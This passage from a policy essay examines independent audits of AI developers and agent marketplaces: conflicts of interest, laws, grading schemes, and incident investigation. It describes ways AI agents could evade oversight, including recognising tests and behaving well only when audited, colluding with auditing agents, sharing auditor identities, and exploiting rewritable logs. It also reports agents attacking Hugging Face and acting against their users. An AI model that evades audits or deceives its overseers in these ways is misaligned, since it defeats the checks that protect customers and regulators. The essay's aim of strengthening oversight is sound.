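The Forum cites its own standard, AEF-1, as one example of how to write such conditions down. Transluce's *Governance* describes AEF-1 as a standard and checklist for independent evaluations, and dates it to December 2025. METR, SecureBio and Transluce were among the first to adopt it, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

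Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that an evaluator can satisfy the AEF-1 standard and still have serious conflicts of interest. The standard's employment check misses people who recently left the company being evaluated, advised it in the past or have a job offer from it. Evaluators must disclose that a competitor owns part of them, but the standard doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. An evaluator's donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also doesn't address an evaluator's fear of not being invited back.

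Some of these gaps have known remedies. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an accounting firm can't audit a company if the company's chief executive or chief financial officer worked for the firm on the company's audit within the past year. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. Evaluators' fear of losing access is harder to remove while the company decides whom to invite.

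In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examined who runs and funds the Forum's twelve member organisations. He found the same people moving between evaluators, AI companies and a small group of charitable funders. For instance, a METR board member was also a founding adviser to Transluce, and the head of another member organisation, Guidelight, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics.

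Such ties don't show that anyone has softened a finding, and METR has published conclusions that embarrassed Anthropic and OpenAI. The few people able to examine these models tend to know one another. But evaluators with similar training and funding may overlook the same things, much as related models do. The Forum also resembles a young self-regulatory organisation, because its members wrote the standard for their own work and Transluce, which founded and chairs it, is one of OpenAI's four assessors.

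### Trade secrets and the right to publish

A month after the promises of editorial freedom, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies feared that embedded evaluators would take secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

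The sources said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI both still wanted strict control over what evaluators publish, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods, findings and publications. It reserves the right to check and approve what new firms write until they know its models better. OpenAI denied wanting to approve entire reports and said it usually cut only confidential details.

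Anthropic distinguishes between old and new evaluators for a practical reason: a newcomer is more likely to misread a test or reveal something by accident. But the right to approve a report includes the right to reject it, and that right applies at the start of the relationship, when the evaluator has the most reason to want to be invited back.

The companies' worries about secrecy are reasonable. Someone who spends months among a company's researchers learns which training methods work, and no contract can make that person forget them. METR now does work at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete directly. Thieves can also target evaluators. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator who holds details of unreleased models is a more attractive target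 than one who tests only released models.

Publication can also create a safety risk, because a method that speeds up AI research at one company could do so at every other company that reads about it. Anthropic gave this reason for removing much of METR's evidence in November, and Liam Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, asked it to explain. White (2026) replied for the company in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that it could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. She conceded that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

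Evidence of risk often consists of trade secrets. To judge how fast a company's models are improving, an evaluator may need to know how much computing power the company uses and what it has changed in training, which its rivals would also like to know. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

These arguments justify screening staff, securing computers and removing technical details, but not changing an evaluator's conclusions or hiding the fact that a company removed evidence. They also don't rule out showing the evidence to someone else who can keep it secret. A parliamentary committee may be a poor place for industrial secrets, but a second evaluator with the same clearance could check METR's interpretation of the evidence.

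The proposed ban on evaluators working at two companies at once would make leaks less likely, but it could also weaken audits. An evaluator could not compare two companies with the same methods at the same time. And because there are so few qualified evaluators, each company might be left with a small pool of evaluators who depended on it.

### Companies that test each other's models

A rival company already has the skill and computing power to examine a leading model, and no obvious reason to judge it too favorably. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

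Each company found faults in the other's models. In Anthropic's simulations, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than Claude to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini declined far less often but gave more wrong answers. But Anthropic also judged o3 to be at least as well aligned overall as its own models.

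This exchange was useful but narrow. Neither company saw the other's training, internal monitoring or unreleased models, which an embedded evaluator is supposed to examine. Extending the exchange that far would be hard, because each company would be giving a competitor access to secrets it wants to protect. Repeated tests could also encourage leniency, because each company knows that the other will soon report on it. There was no sign of leniency in 2025, and both companies' willingness to publish unflattering results about themselves is evidence against it.

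In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had come close to an agreement that would go further.

### Pledges and laws in the United States

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 applies the same promise to more companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same date, each is to set up an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

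The pledges are voluntary, and no deadline applies to the auditors' work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the point is correct. A company could meet its pledge with a months-long investigation or with a brief check of its paperwork by a firm that helped design the controls.

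Illinois has gone further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which requires developers of frontier models to undergo an annual audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that the audits support the Act's main duty, to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The Act also sets rules for accessing, keeping and publishing the audit results.

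This removes a large developer's option of having no auditor, so a missing report is less ambiguous. But the Coalition's outline of the Act doesn't take the choice of auditor away from the developer. If developers do choose, their auditors will have the same reason to be lenient as Gujarat's auditors had before the reform.

Other states have started by regulating the auditors. California's SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a public register and bars unregistered firms from offering AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of how to license auditors. A register can exclude an incompetent or dishonest firm only if someone discovers the problem. Gujarat's regulator had a similar power but little evidence to act on.

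The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims now rest on companies' own tests or on outside firms that the companies select. Anthropic has said it prefers pooled or government funding, which suggests that at least one developer might accept part of the proposal.

### The European code and an international standard

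The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, but doesn't require outside evaluators. Companies may sign a code of practice from July 2025 to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, in addition to testing it themselves. They may skip the independent testing if the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if they have searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. The code's example of a sufficient search is a public call lasting 20 business days.

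The exception for a failed search allows for the scarcity of evaluators, but a company could also benefit from it by offering terms that no evaluator would accept. Under the code, the developer chooses the evaluator. The code also largely leaves open how much access is "appropriate", and outsiders often get little time and technical information. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports the outcome of a workshop held by the EU's AI Office on what should count as qualified and independent.

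The code protects evaluators against reprisal more strongly than most private agreements do. Signatories also promise to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access after release, and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing in good faith and publishing what they find. A company's disclosure policy may normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

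The AI Act also empowers the European Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Of the arrangements here, this is the clearest case where someone other than the developer can choose the evaluator. As with the electricity companies and their regulator, this power may influence developers even if the Commission seldom uses it, as long as they believe it could.

For most uses that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, the supplier assesses its own compliance. Some biometric systems need a certificate from an outside body, which the supplier chooses and pays.

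Companies can also obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the firms that issue the certificates. It builds on general certification rules, under which a firm that has advised a client on its management system must normally wait two years before certifying that system. This addresses the self-review threat, though the client still chooses the certifier and pays it. The certificate covers the company's procedures for managing AI, so a company could follow them all and still release a model that deceives its users.

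### What happened in New York City

New York City is the one place where mandatory AI audits have a track record. It has enforced Local Law 144, which covers hiring software, since July 2023. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, for example, the ratio of the two rates is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

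Under the city's definition, an independent auditor must have had no part in using, developing or distributing the tool. During the audit, the auditor also must not work for the employer or the tool's supplier, or have a financial interest in either. But the employer or the supplier can choose the auditor and pay the fee.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5 per cent, and the notices that the law requires for candidates from 13. Many of the others may have complied, because the law covers only tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is breaking the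 law or has nothing to report.

The city did little to check whether companies complied with the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints in the law's first two years. Candidates seldom know that software rejected them, and three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department had checked 32 companies and found one apparent breach, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17.

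That second look was a check on the regulator. If all 17 were real breaches, the department had caught about 6 per cent of them. Illinois should find it easier to spot a missing report, since far fewer companies develop frontier models than use hiring software. But the state will need someone to repeat part of the auditors' work to learn whether the reports are accurate.

### Grading the depth of an audit

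The term "independent" can be used for both a New York bias audit, which can consist of a few ratios calculated from an employer's data, and METR's eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels to grade how much confidence an audit of an AI developer can support.

At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At higher levels, they have more time and access and rely less on the company's word. At AAL-4, verification is continuous and should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors, which might make it strong enough to support an international treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

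The levels would make the White House pledges easier to compare. If two companies both announced in January that they had hired an auditor, a reader could see from the levels that one audit relied on documents the company selected, while the other included interviews and a search of internal records. Even the deepest recent investigations fall far short of AAL-4. OpenAI supplied the transcripts for the Hugging Face inquiry, and Anthropic supplied the data on its own research, so a determined deception by either company might have succeeded.

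A high level should mean that the auditor was likely to see a fault, which raises c in the surfacing probability. It is weaker evidence about r, the chance that the auditor then reports the fault, because r also depends on who chose the auditor and who decides whether to invite it back. A company could let one favoured firm see everything but keep it cautious about reporting faults by reviewing its contract every year.

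## What separation an audit of an agent ecosystem would need

When agents run by different operators deal with one another, customers can lose money even if every agent follows its operator's rules. No operator holds the whole record, and it isn't obvious which company to audit. The auditor has to be separate from all the operators and still be able to see all their records.

### Grading how separate an auditor is

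Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 (worst) to 3 (best) on three scales: who controls the auditor, who could have altered the evidence unnoticed, and which technical components the auditor shares with the auditee.

An auditing agent scores 0 for separation of components if it uses the same model, instructions and tools as the agent it audits. It scores 1 if it runs on a different version of the model but still shares tools or computers, and 2 if its model and tools come from another supplier. It scores 3 only if the two agents share no trained component. That normally requires models from several suppliers plus a rule-based check that anyone can rerun, on data the auditor obtained by a separate route. If either side won't disclose what it runs on, the score can't exceed 1.

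An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. Ghanem and Al-Bander reason that defeating one safeguard is enough to get an undeserved clean report. A captured auditor will approve anything, an auditor using the same model as the auditee misses the same faults, and altered records can support any story. An audit therefore gets 0 if the auditor runs the auditee's model on the auditee's own account of itself, even if a regulator appointed the auditor.

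They compared this rule with others by calculating how well an audit with each of the 64 possible combinations of grades would work in their model. Averaging the grades overrated the audit in 92 per cent of combinations, and taking the lowest did so in 27 per cent. But audits with the same overall grade of 1 caught anywhere from none to 52 per cent of the faults they were worst at catching, so Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to publish all three grades.

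### A comparison built on assumptions

The calculations concern a purchasing agent and four kinds of fault that it has missed or can't prevent. A supplier's note may contain a hidden instruction that suppresses a warning, an invoice may be a duplicate with altered payee details, an operator may rewrite the log afterwards, and the agent may secretly coordinate with the auditing agent.

For each kind, the model multiplies three numbers: whether the evidence contains a usable record (1 or 0), the chance that the auditing agent catches the fault, and the chance that the auditor reports it. These correspond to e, c and r in the surfacing probability. The model has no equivalent of u, the chance that someone publishes the report.

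| Arrangement | Grades for control, components, evidence | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Worst of the four faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model, ordinary logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model, witnessed logs | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 90% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different models, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 60% | 60% | 51.6% |
| Regulator's auditor, different models, ordinary logs | 3, 3, 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
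| Outside firm, different models, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 90% | 90% | 77.3% |
| Regulator's auditor, different models, attested records | 3, 3, 3 | 100% | 100% | 85.9% |

The internal team with the same model surfaces 5.9 per cent of the faults that its logs can show, and none of the others. On the faults each handles worst, the outside firm with different models and attested records surfaces 77.3 per cent, while the internal team surfaces none.

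All these percentages are calculated from assumptions, not measurements. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90 per cent of a same-model auditor's misses have a common cause and that an internal team reports 60 per cent of what it catches. Over the range of values they consider plausible, the 5.9 per cent figure varies from 2.0 to 15.7 per cent. The 77.3 per cent figure falls to 45.8 per cent if models from several suppliers do no better than a single different model on faults that the rule-based check doesn't cover. The calculations also leave out false alarms and anything the audit staff would find through their own tests.

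The zeros are more certain than the other figures, because an auditor who reads only logs that the operator can rewrite cannot tell whether the operator has rewritten them. The table also suggests that an operator looking for its own faults should give its internal auditors a different model and better records before paying an outside firm to run the same model.

Outsiders may see less than the internal team's 51.6 per cent, because the company decides what to publish. If the outside firm publishes everything it reports, the internal team still does better than the firm's 8.9 per cent as long as the company publishes more than about 17 per cent of what its team reports.

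### One fault and three audits

In a hypothetical online marketplace, agents buy and sell services for businesses. A hotel's agent requests a cleaning crew for nine o'clock on Monday. The confirmation is slow, so the agent sends the request again. A booking company's agent treats the repeat as a second booking and bills the hotel £120 for each. The booking company pays a cleaning firm a flat monthly fee to supply crews. The firm's agent combines requests for the same place and time, so it sends one crew and marks both bookings complete. The hotel pays £240 for one visit.

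Each agent followed a sensible rule, because messages sometimes get lost, some hotels want two crews, and combining identical requests usually prevents a wasted trip. An auditor who looked for a faulty agent wouldn't find one, because the harm came from how the rules interacted.

Suppose each operator audits its own agent with a second agent on the same model, as in the table's first row. The hotel's log contains two bookings, two invoices and two completion notices, which all match, as do the booking company's records. The cleaning firm's log contains one visit for two bookings, which its rules allow, and the firm received the fee it expected. All three operators honestly report that they found nothing wrong. More capable models wouldn't help, and neither would top grades on all three scales if the audit covered only the hotel. The grades measure an auditor's separation from the auditee,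 but an ecosystem audit also needs to cover every operator involved.

Suppose the marketplace company hires an outside auditor, which collects all three logs and compares them using a rule-based check and a model that none of the operators uses (grades 2, 3, 1). The auditor can see that the hotel paid for two visits and received one. But the operators still control their logs. The booking company would have to refund the money, so it has a reason to ask the cleaning firm to split the visit into two entries before the auditor arrives. The marketplace chose the auditor, and it may also earn commission on every booking, including duplicates.

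In a third arrangement, a public body or shared fund assigns the auditor. Operators must open the relevant records as a condition of trading, and they send fingerprints of their logs to an outside witness every hour (3, 3, 2). The auditor makes the same comparison and finds the duplicate, but can now also detect later changes to the cleaning firm's log, and nobody in the market can replace the auditor for reporting the fault. The cleaning firm could still record a false second visit in its original log. The auditor would need a record from outside the firm to catch that, such as the hotel's record of who entered the building.

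Someone must also be able to act on the finding. The simplest fix is a market-wide rule that a repeated request must carry the original request's number, which only the marketplace can impose. On the open internet, where no one sets common rules, an auditor could find this fault and have nobody to report it to.

Finding an auditor that runs on a different model can also be harder for an ecosystem than for a single company. If the three operators' agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, an auditor that uses any of these shares a model with one of the operators. A rule-based comparison can detect duplicate bookings without a model. For faults that take judgement to detect, the auditor may have to use a weaker model from another developer.

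### Who should pay and appoint the auditor

No operator in the example has much reason to pay for an audit of all three. The hotel lost £120, the cleaning firm lost nothing and the booking company gained. If the fault affects one booking in 500 and the market handles a million bookings a year, customers lose £240,000 a year. A levy of 5p per booking would pay for a £50,000 audit. A shared fund can collect the levy and assign the auditor, so that the audited parties no longer choose or pay the auditor, as in the Gujarat reform.

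For AI evaluation more generally, the Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators. Charitable donations already fund some evaluators, but some donors have an interest in the result. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that in 2025 Transluce received 32 per cent of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from OpenAI employees, as unrestricted personal donations. It took nothing directly from AI developers and had carried out no paid evaluations. But a donor whose wealth is mostly in one company's shares could lose money if a report criticises that company, even if the donor has no say in what the report contains.

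A compulsory levy would reduce the dependence on such donors, but other ties would remain. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who co-founded the company he now evaluates and whose father's charity funds his new organisation. During the evaluation his sister, who still works at the company, offers him a job there at four times his salary. A levy would replace the charity's money, but only a rule about future employment would deal with the job offer.

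The operators that pay most into the fund could gain influence over it, especially if they expect seats on its board. Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors to choose from. If only three firms can do the work and two of them advise operators in the market, one eligible firm remains and the assignment cannot be random.

### Public or private auditors

Stein and colleagues compared who does the auditing in nine industries. Public bodies tended to do more of it where failures could badly harm outsiders, the risks were uncertain, checking was expensive, or auditors needed sensitive information, as in nuclear cybersecurity and aviation safety. Private auditors did most audits of company accounts and radio devices, where failures do less harm and there are too many audits for a public body to do them all.

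They turn this into a sequence of questions for governments. A government first asks whether the audit is critical enough to need an auditor whom the auditee didn't choose. If it is, the government asks who has the staff, skills and access, or could acquire them at reasonable cost, and picks the type of auditor accordingly. Some of the underlying measurements are rough, such as measuring public concern by counting Google News results.

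Stein and colleagues wrote about the developers of advanced models, but their questions also apply to a market of agents. Hotel bookings are numerous and a mistake costs little, so private auditors could examine them, with a public body assigning the auditors and rechecking their work. If agents traded electricity for a national grid, a shared fault could cut off power to millions of people, so there would be a stronger case for a public body to do the audit itself.

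A bill from July 2026 combines the two for AI developers. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* (2026) reports that six US House members from both parties proposed independent security audits for developers of the most powerful models. The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors. Accreditation lets a government use private expertise, but it doesn't by itself stop a developer from choosing the most lenient accredited firm.

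A public auditor needs scarce specialists. Stein and colleagues report that technical specialists make up more than 70 per cent of auditing teams at the US Food and Drug Administration, and they assume that some AI audits may need up to a dozen people to examine a single threat. They suggest that a public body keep a pool of accredited outside experts to call on when demand rises. Many of these experts would probably have worked for the audited companies or hope to work for them, so the public body would still have to check each one for conflicts of interest.

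### Identifying agents and joining their logs

To compare logs from different operators, an auditor has to know which entries concern the same agent and the same transaction. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes a theoretical design that gives every agent a cryptographic identifier linked to a fingerprint of its model's architecture and weights. If anyone changes the model, the agent loses its certificate and needs a new audit. An agent may delegate a task only to another agent with sufficient certification, and the delegating agent remains liable for the result. The log records the delegation, so an investigator can follow a failed task from one agent to the next.

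This would help to trace the hotel's request, but it wouldn't have prevented the duplicate. All three agents could have held valid certificates, because each would have passed a test on its own. An identifier linked only to the model also wouldn't show when an operator had changed an agent's behaviour by rewriting its instructions, and an operator that rents its model may be unable to supply a fingerprint of the weights. The identifier should therefore also cover the instructions and tools, and name the responsible operator. Otherwise an operator could replace an agent that had a bad record with a "new" one.

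Competitors won't want to open their full logs. A seller's agent may have logged the lowest price it would accept, and a buyer's agent may have logged guests' personal details. Routine checks need much less. The auditor could compare transaction numbers, times, prices and outcomes, and ask for more only when they don't match.

Deeper access becomes important once something has gone wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that existing incident reports rely mostly on public data, which leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought or browser history. The duplicate invoice shows what happened to the hotel, but an auditor would need the agents' instructions and messages to find out why.

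### Tests that agents can't recognise

An audit based on logs finds faults that have already occurred. Tests can find others before they do harm, but METR and Apollo Research have both warned that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Suppose a reviewing agent catches 95 per cent of faults when it recognises a test and 50 per cent otherwise. If it recognises four tests in five, it will score 86 per cent on the tests but catch only half of the faults in real work.

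How often an agent suspects a test matters less than whether it can tell tests from real tasks. An agent that suspects a test in nearly every task, real or not, cannot reserve its good behaviour for the auditor. An agent that rarely suspects a test but is right when it does is more worrying, because it could behave well only when audited.

In a marketplace, an auditor can make a test hard to recognise by making it a real transaction. The auditor's agent books a cleaning crew, pays for it and records whether the crew arrives. To check for duplicates, the agent sends the same request twice and counts the invoices. To the other agents, this looks like an ordinary customer resending a request because of a slow connection. This method can't safely test whether agents would attack another company's computers. An auditor would still have to simulate the most dangerous situations, and those simulations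 may be easier to recognise.

Permanent identifiers make secret tests harder, because once agents learn which identifier belongs to the auditor, they can treat the auditor differently or tell other agents. A registry could solve this by issuing the auditor a set of ordinary-looking identities and revealing them after the test. Someone outside the market would have to supervise this, because the same arrangement could let a dishonest registry create fake customers.

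The timing of tests also has to be hard to predict. In Baxi's design, the chance of a surprise audit rises with the time since the last one. If the weekly chance is 1 per cent one week after an audit, it is about 39 per cent after 50 weeks, so an agent that has just passed is unlikely to be audited again soon. If the weekly chance were constant, the time since the last audit would not help the agent's operator predict the next one.

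Baxi also lowers a certificate's score as it ages, and describes the decline as slow at first and faster later. But the exponential formula in the design makes the score fall fastest at first. For example, a score of 0.8 that halves every six months would lose 0.4 in the first six months and 0.2 in the next. This would hurt operators that have just paid for an audit, so a fixed expiry date might work better.

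### An accident investigator for AI

An accident investigator starts with the harm and traces its causes across whichever organisations are involved, while an auditor usually starts with one organisation and looks for faults. The investigator's approach suits a fault that involves several operators. The usual model is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* describes it as an independent federal agency that investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and significant accidents in other transport, determines the probable cause and recommends how to prevent a repeat.

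After the attack on Hugging Face, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI called for a similar body for serious AI incidents. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they want it to be able to compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in experts such as METR. The NTSB can require aircraft operators to preserve wreckage and records, and an AI investigator would need an equivalent power over logs and models. By the time METR arrived, OpenAI had already deactivated the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

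Arnold and Llerena would also protect companies. An investigation would open only after a clearly defined trigger and cover only that incident, and the law would protect some confidential information. In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* that members of Congress from both parties had proposed a board covering cyber and AI incidents.

According to The Decoder, METR wants the investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They could then test a suspected cause by removing part of the training data and training again. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests publishing the basic facts sooner.

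At that pace, an investigator could take on only a small share of cases. METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. If five people spent two months on each, the work would occupy about 37 people for a year. A market with millions of transactions could produce far more cases, most of them trivial. The investigator would need a threshold for serious harm and a way to count small incidents, because a £120 duplicate that has happened 2,000 times deserves an investigation.

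The party that suffers the harm should also be able to ask for an investigation. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to discover that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, which had by then contacted the FBI. But an investigator can't replace routine audits, because it depends on someone noticing the harm. Paying twice is easier to overlook than a plane crash, and the hotel may never notice that it did.

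### When someone captures the overseer

Taking power from operators gives it to whoever appoints the auditors and investigators. The NTSB began as an independent agency in 1967, but it reported administratively to the Department of Transportation, which also contained the aviation regulator it investigated. Congress ended that arrangement in 1975. The president still nominates the five board members, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. Local 10's *Trump administration abruptly removes the vice chair* (2025) shows that these terms don't fully protect members from removal.

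Companies can influence an investigator through their expertise. The NTSB lets companies involved in an accident send representatives to help with the technical work, because those companies know the aircraft best. A RAND study recommended that the board rely less on these representatives and more on independent investigators, according to the encyclopedia article *National Transportation Safety Board*. An investigator of AI agents would face the same choice, and might depend even more on the developer, because few outsiders know how a particular model was trained.

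People also disagree about who counts as neutral. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has funded much work on AI risk. Government staff who replaced these evaluators could have different biases.

Dividing the powers would be safer. One body could collect the levy, another could assign auditors by lot, and the investigator could report directly to the legislature. Auditors should be free to publish without approval from any of them. This costs more and makes companies deal with several bodies, but an operator or a government would have to influence more than one of them to suppress a finding.

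### Checking the auditors and their tools

Auditors will need AI to read the logs of a large market, and the AI may end up making more of the decisions than they intend. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people tried to provoke failures in shopping assistants, both with and without AI help. One agent suggested attacks, a second flagged possible failures and a third drafted the report. The help raised the average success rate of attacks from 4.0 to 14.2 per cent and led participants to try a wider range of attacks. But participants often accepted the agents' flags and drafts with little change.

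Ghanem and Al-Bander would require an audit's opinion to come from a named person with the authority to refuse. The result from Park and colleagues suggests that this person's signature may mean little if they mostly approve what the agent wrote. The check would be more independent if a person judged a sample of cases before seeing the agent's verdicts.

The tools need testing as well. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a review by Britain's audit regulator, which found that none of the six largest firms formally monitored how automated tools affected the quality of their audits. They want auditors to publish both how often a tool misses faults and how often it raises false alarms, because a tool could avoid missing any faults by flagging everything. They also apply their three grades to the auditing agent, so its actions need a reliable log too.

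In one example, a verification company tested its tool on 60 clean cases and got no false alarms. That is a good start, but a tool that wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean cases would still get this result about 5 per cent of the time. In a market with a million bookings, a false-alarm rate that high would mean 50,000 false accusations.

Testers should also attack the tools deliberately. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Whoever assigns the auditors could commission similar attacks on the auditors' tools. They could also have a second auditor repeat a random share of audits, including those with clean reports, without seeing the first verdict. The assigning body can publish the test cases and answers after each round, so that anyone can repeat the calculation and check the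 second auditor too.

### When the company has the better model

Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* points out that AI companies use their most capable models internally, often months before release. An outside auditor with only released models may have to judge the work of a system more capable than its own. That gap hardly matters for matching payments with visits, but it could matter a great deal for finding a subtle flaw that an agent has hidden in a large program.

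The auditor could use the company's best model, as METR did when it used an OpenAI model to read the Hugging Face transcripts. That model may miss or excuse the agents' faults, but the auditor can reduce this risk by using it only to search for them. A person, a rule-based check or a weaker model from another developer then verifies the evidence for each reported fault, which is often easier than finding the fault. The auditor gives little weight to a report of no faults.

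Most operators in a marketplace don't have this advantage over an auditor. The hotel rents its agent's model, and the auditor can usually rent an equally capable one. A developer would have the advantage if it let its own agents trade there on an unreleased model, but the marketplace could refuse to admit those agents until the auditor had access to the same model.
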